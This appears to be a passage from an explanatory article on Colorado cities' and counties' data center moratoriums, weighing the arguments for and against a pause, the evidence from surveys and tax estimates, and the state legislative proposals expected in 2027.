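Denver's working group, due to report by May 2027, has a wider task than the county planners had. *Colorado Moratoria* lists possible changes to the city's zoning, building, energy and environmental codes. Zoning is complicated because most of the city's data centers share buildings with other uses. Axios reported that the few that occupy entire buildings range from 53,000 to 188,000 square feet. A 1,000-foot setback like Larimer County's would make little sense for servers in an office tower, and in a dense city it could rule out most industrial land.

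Jefferson County has until March 2027 to finish its rules. Denver7 reported that when the county extended its moratorium in May, it planned to spend the next ten months gathering public input and developing policies. The title of a podcast episode about the same vote, Kim Monson News Briefings' *Jefferson County extends data center moratorium to March 2027* (2026), refers to a required setback of 1,500 feet from homes, which would be unusually large. The title is weak evidence for a binding rule, because a final setback in May would have been surprisingly early. The 1,500 feet may have been a proposal or a misunderstanding.

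## The case for a pause and the case against it

Supporters of the moratoriums argue that existing codes don't fit data centers, and that developers could gain rights under those codes before new rules exist. They also say that data centers' effects may be large and are poorly measured, that a pause gives officials enough time to write rules, and that waiting does little harm. Colorado's record best supports the two arguments about existing codes. Opponents mainly dispute the claim that waiting does little harm, but they have not identified a data center that left Colorado because of a moratorium.

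### Old codes and late applications

Few opponents of a pause defend the old codes. Rocky Mountain Voice reports that Denver had no zoning code specific to data centers and no energy requirements for them. The better objection is that a government can write new rules while it keeps accepting applications, as Weld County did. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion article in The Seattle Times, argues that full-cost electric rates, water standards, and siting and noise ordinances would each address a specific concern, and that Seattle could study the effects of data centers without halting applications.

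Aurora first chose to write development standards without a pause. In August, Mayor Mike Coffman cast the tiebreaking vote against council member Amy Wiles's proposal for a six-month moratorium, and the council instead passed Curtis Gardner's resolution to write the standards, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*. By October 5, Coffman wanted to halt Vantage Data Centers' proposed Trident project "regardless of the litigation risk," Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*.

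Microsoft applied that same month to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in northeast Aurora. The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026) reports that the company revised the application on November 20 and that the city's review cycle began on November 23, hours before the council adopted its moratorium. Microsoft was still going ahead with the project on December 1, according to Harford's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026).

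Microsoft already owned the land, and planning a building that size probably took longer than the council's fall debate, so the timing does not prove that the company was racing the council. The argument for a pause depends little on Microsoft's motive, because Wiles's moratorium would have been in force in October and might have kept the application out.

Aurora's experience also suggests that a long public debate gives developers time to file applications. Phillips County avoided this by pausing through an emergency resolution, but it acted before residents could comment. The risk of filings during a debate is smaller where no developer has shown interest.

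### Poorly measured effects

Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because analysts lack companies' private data on construction and operations. In Memphis, where residents feared that turbines at an xAI data center would worsen the air, a community organization began its own pollution monitoring. Colorado officials face a similar lack of data on water, since no state law requires data centers to report how much they use.

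Some critics of the moratoriums think the fears about electricity bills are exaggerated. Complete Colorado cites a study by the Institute for Energy Research, a Washington nonprofit that favors free markets. The study found no statistically significant relationship between the concentration of data centers and faster increases in electricity rates, either from 2015 to 2025 or from 2021 to 2025.

The study is useful evidence against the claim that data centers always raise bills, but a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance if rates vary for many other reasons. Past rates are also a limited guide to future rates at Xcel, which is short of generating capacity and would have to build more. According to the article, customers could see increases in the future, but policy would be more to blame than data centers.

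Uncertainty about the effects of data centers is a good reason to study them, but stopping new ones does not produce measurements, so officials have to collect those from data centers that already operate. Denver has about 50, and CoreSite expected its first north Denver building to start operating in late 2026. The city's working group could have several months of noise, water and generator records from that building before its May deadline, if CoreSite shares them or the city can require them.

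### Enough time to write rules

Six months was enough for Logan and Boulder counties to write data center rules, but Larimer County expects to need more than a year. The difference is partly due to how much each county wants to allow. Boulder County's near-ban required few detailed standards, while Larimer County has to write conditions for the mid-sized data centers it would permit. A six-month moratorium may therefore favor strict limits, because they take less time to draft than detailed conditions.

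A local moratorium cannot settle who pays for new power plants, however long it lasts, because that depends on the state utilities commission. Delaying a moratorium can make it longer. In August, Aurora rejected one that would have ended around February 2027, and the one it adopted in November lasts about seven months longer.

### Jobs and tax revenue

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, argues that moratoriums discourage investment and signal that a place is "closed for business." Dan Diorio, its vice president of state policy, told Wilson that the industry pays taxes and supports stable, well-paid careers. He wants local leaders to write reasonable rules with the industry instead of pausing. In a statement quoted by Complete Colorado, he warned that other large employers would notice the signal.

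Most of Colorado's moratoriums apply only to data centers and have an end date, so they give a manufacturer limited reason to worry about investing in those places. A manufacturer might well hesitate, though, to invest in a county that halts a lawful business with little notice, and Lochbuie's five-year moratorium is a much stronger reason to hesitate than a six-month one.

The Independence Institute objected when Denver announced its moratorium. Downtown Denver's office vacancy rate was 38.2 percent at the end of 2025, and the institute's *Bad and Worse for Data Centers in Colorado* argues that a city in that position should welcome any commercial occupant willing to pay property taxes. The institute also considers it strange to adopt a citywide moratorium that might not stop the project that prompted it.

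The vacancy figure matters mainly for smaller data centers, because most of those in Denver share buildings with other uses. It has little to do with CoreSite, which is building on a former concrete plant site. Denver's moratorium has no minimum size, so it could block a company that wanted to fill two empty office floors with servers. A threshold like Broomfield's 10 MW would probably let that company apply while pausing large projects.

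The most specific Colorado tax estimate is about $15.5 million a year in sales, use and property taxes from CoreSite's first building. Denver's economic development office, which promotes business, made the sales tax estimate, and CoreSite, which wanted tax breaks, publicizes it. The $9 million incentive CoreSite requested would have used up about seven months of that revenue.

If a one-year moratorium delayed a similar building, Denver would collect the money a year later. It would lose the full amount only if the company built elsewhere. The moratorium has probably not delayed CoreSite's later buildings yet, so the city may not have lost any money on them.

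A city can also lose revenue by offering tax incentives to compete for projects. In early November, Aurora's council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers, and another attempt at a moratorium failed at the same meeting (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). Council member Alison Coombs noted that the council already votes on every sales and use tax incentive that comes before it.

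Construction unions have a more immediate interest. The advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) quotes Zachary Esquibel, business manager of the Denver electrical workers' union, calling data centers one of the most significant sources of jobs in the modern economy, especially for skilled trades. The Sum & Substance reports in *Despite bill death, negotiations on potential data-center incentives continue* that Representative Junie Joseph of Boulder has criticized those jobs as temporary.

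An electrician's work on one building is temporary, but a series of buildings can provide steady work. The union representative at Denver's hearing spoke of at least ten years of wages and benefits. A pause may be harder on construction workers than on a city budget, because the city can collect delayed taxes later, while an electrician who is out of work for several months does not recover the lost wages.

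Permanent jobs are much less certain. Most of the 200 that Global AI has promised in Weld County depend on later phases that the county has not approved.

### Whether projects move next door

Opponents also argue that a moratorium drives projects elsewhere. The Independence Institute suggested that Colorado might as well put up a sign sending data centers to Wyoming. Complete Colorado, which the institute publishes, asserts that the state is already losing projects to Wyoming but does not name one. Good evidence for this argument would be a case in which a developer planned to build in a place with a moratorium, then built somewhere else because of it.

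By October 22, Vantage was looking for another site for its Trident data center and had asked Aurora to hold off on both its new regulations and a moratorium, according to Harford's *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (2026). The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) reports that the company dropped its original site a month later. Harford attributes the decision to community concerns about nearby neighborhoods.

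Aurora had no moratorium when Vantage began its search, so neighborhood opposition better explains the search, although the threat of a moratorium may have added pressure. The moratorium could still affect where Trident goes next. A new site in Aurora would presumably need a new application, which the city could refuse until September 2027. The neighbors who fought Trident may get a different data center because of Microsoft's application.

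Other Colorado cases don't fit the displacement argument well. Global AI bought its Weld County property in November 2025, about two months before neighboring Larimer County adopted its moratorium. In Logan County, officials still expected a $15 billion proposal after their moratorium had ended.

Tax breaks and electricity probably influence the largest developers more than a temporary pause does. Howard Geller of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project told Booth that these developers tend to go where the subsidies are (*What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*, 2026). More than 30 other states offer incentives that Colorado lacks.

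Texas also lets data centers choose their own power suppliers. David Hurlbut, who helped write many of the state's rules on electricity choice, argues that this would keep attracting them even without the tax breaks. Hurlbut (2026), in *A Smarter Way to Bring Data Centers to Colorado*, puts those breaks at $1.3 billion this year, citing the state comptroller. Colorado could lose projects to states like Texas even without moratoriums.

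The giant projects in Utah and New Mexico are weak evidence of displacement. New Mexico's 2,500 MW Project Jupiter is larger than any project a Colorado moratorium is known to have stopped. Moving to another state also may not spare a developer from opposition. Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026) reports that the developer of Utah's Stratos project halved its plans before construction because of local backlash.

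Many Utah residents paid a $15 fee to file comments against moving 1,900 acre-feet of water from a ranch to Stratos. That much water is about twice the most CoreSite's full Denver campus would use in a year.

Permanent rules are more likely than short moratoriums to push projects elsewhere. A company willing to wait six months for Boulder County to finish its code would still have to build elsewhere if a permanent 50 kW limit ruled out its project. Larimer County's draft limit could likewise send larger projects to neighboring Weld County.

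### What the surveys measure

A Gallup poll cited by Wilson found that about 70 percent of Americans oppose building a data center in their town. This is the best available survey because Gallup polls a nationally representative sample and has no stake in Colorado's rules. Opinion in Colorado could still differ from the national figure. The question was also about construction, and someone who opposes a local data center might prefer a ban, strict rules or a different site to a moratorium.

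Senator Cathy Kipp has argued for state regulation by citing a poll that found higher support for rules, at 91 percent, according to Kiowa County Press' *Both Colorado data center bills rejected*. Conservation Colorado, an environmental group with an interest in the result, paid for the poll, so the exact wording of the question matters.

Even if the 91 percent figure is accurate, it does not show that Coloradans want moratoriums, because a person could support rules and still oppose every pause in the state. Even the industry's trade association says it wants "reasonable regulatory frameworks."

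In Larimer County's survey, 94 percent of respondents were opposed, but people chose whether to answer, and those with strong objections had more reason to. Respondents made up only about 2 percent of the county's population. The survey is therefore better evidence that more than 6,000 people cared enough to object than that 94 percent of residents are opposed.

Commissioners may reasonably pay attention to those 6,000 people, who are likely to attend hearings and vote. But to learn what the whole county wants, they would need to survey a random sample of residents. Asking about specific conditions would help them more than asking about general support, because a resident who opposes data centers might accept a 5 MW one that used no water for cooling.

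### What follows a moratorium

Representative Kyle Brown asked what governments should do once a moratorium ends. Brookings argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent, and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Otherwise, public anger is likely to continue. A pause also does little about projects already under construction, which need separate oversight.

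Brookings recommends reporting or auditing requirements and community benefit agreements, in which a developer makes commitments to the surrounding community. CoreSite has said it wants to negotiate a binding agreement with its neighbors, and the city could encourage such an agreement with or without a moratorium.

Several Colorado disputes began with a lack of information. Complete Colorado reported that the mayor and other officials in Walsenburg, in southern Colorado, learned of a planned data center only when a Denver Gazette reporter called. Parker had shown its data center on an online development map since 2021, but many residents found out only a few months before August. In Aurora, resident Dan Bergander wants a plain summary of Microsoft's plans, including whether this building is the first of several.

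A rule requiring early public notice could have helped in all three places without stopping any applications. Residents who know about a project may still object to its size or location. But if a moratorium expires without such a rule, the next neighbors will be just as poorly informed.

The Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate's *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026) calls for a statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers and, until that takes effect, a moratorium or ban by every local government. The state could lift its moratorium once it had enforceable protections for the climate, water, air and public health, and agencies with enough money to enforce them. Communities would also have the right to refuse projects.

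This would avoid the gap that worries Brown, but the moratorium would have no end date. The legislature could not pass a narrower bill in 2026, so meeting all the coalition's conditions might take years. Developers would have little reason to treat such a moratorium differently from a ban.

### Proposals for 2027

People on both sides of the dispute dislike leaving the rules to each city and county, though they want very different rules. Complete Colorado complained of a "patchwork of local regulation," and Tara Miller, who belongs to a residents' group that opposed Trident, also used the word "patchwork" when she called for state rules.

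The legislature convenes on January 11, the same day Larimer County's commissioners are due to consider their draft. Focal News reports that Joseph is preparing a bill to halt new hyperscale data centers until the state adopts comprehensive protections for communities, water and energy costs. She also favored a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Jared Polis would not consider one.

Joseph's bill may affect few of the projects now in dispute. Focal News describes the bill's targets as data centers that can need hundreds of megawatts. CoreSite's full campus, Project Taurus in Colorado Springs, and the first phase of Global AI's project are each smaller than 100 MW. The bill could matter more for Global AI's later phases or a very large proposal in Logan County, depending on how it defines "hyperscale."

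Kipp and Brown are working on a new version of their failed compromise but have not given details. They have kept talking with labor groups, developers and technology companies. Their 2026 effort had to satisfy both unions that wanted incentives and groups that, a sponsor told Best, would have preferred a moratorium or a ban.

Kipp expects another bill offering tax incentives but doubts that it will be popular. It will probably be modeled on the 2026 bill by Representative Alex Valdez, who is term-limited. Kathy White, director of the Colorado Fiscal Institute, opposed that bill because the state faced a budget shortfall of nearly $1 billion, Earthjustice reported. At least 28 of the 38 states that had adopted sales tax incentives for data centers considered rolling them back this year, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures analysis cited in the Kiowa County Press.

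Lawmakers could also revive House Bill 26-1246, another bill that failed in 2026. It would have let a utility build a separate electric system for a single large customer, such as a data center, without the usual approval from the utilities commission. Complete Colorado supports this approach because the data center and its utility would bear the cost. The approach would do less to address pollution or water use, and local zoning would matter even more without the commission's review.

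Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants one of the first laws he signs to regulate data centers and include protections against higher electric bills. He is open to tax incentives in communities that are losing coal plants, and sees data centers as a possible source of jobs in Pueblo and northwestern Colorado. A spokesperson said he does not want data centers forced on towns that oppose them.

Local governments in those areas have taken different positions. Pueblo and Pueblo County supported discounted electricity for large businesses, and the northwestern town of Hayden allows data centers within size and power limits. Rio Blanco County, also in the northwest, adopted a moratorium in July. So even an incentive limited to coal communities would need local consent to fit Weiser's position.

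Bev Stables, a lobbyist for the Colorado Municipal League, said lawmakers could direct state officials to give local governments a framework for regulating data centers. Model codes like those in the failed Senate Bill 102 would probably come too late for several governments now writing rules.

The legislative session lasts until May. Larimer County's moratorium expires in February and Jefferson County's in March, so both may have to adopt permanent rules or extend their moratoriums before they know what the state will require. Denver's expires on May 21, soon after the session ends. Broomfield's longer moratorium gives it more time to adjust.
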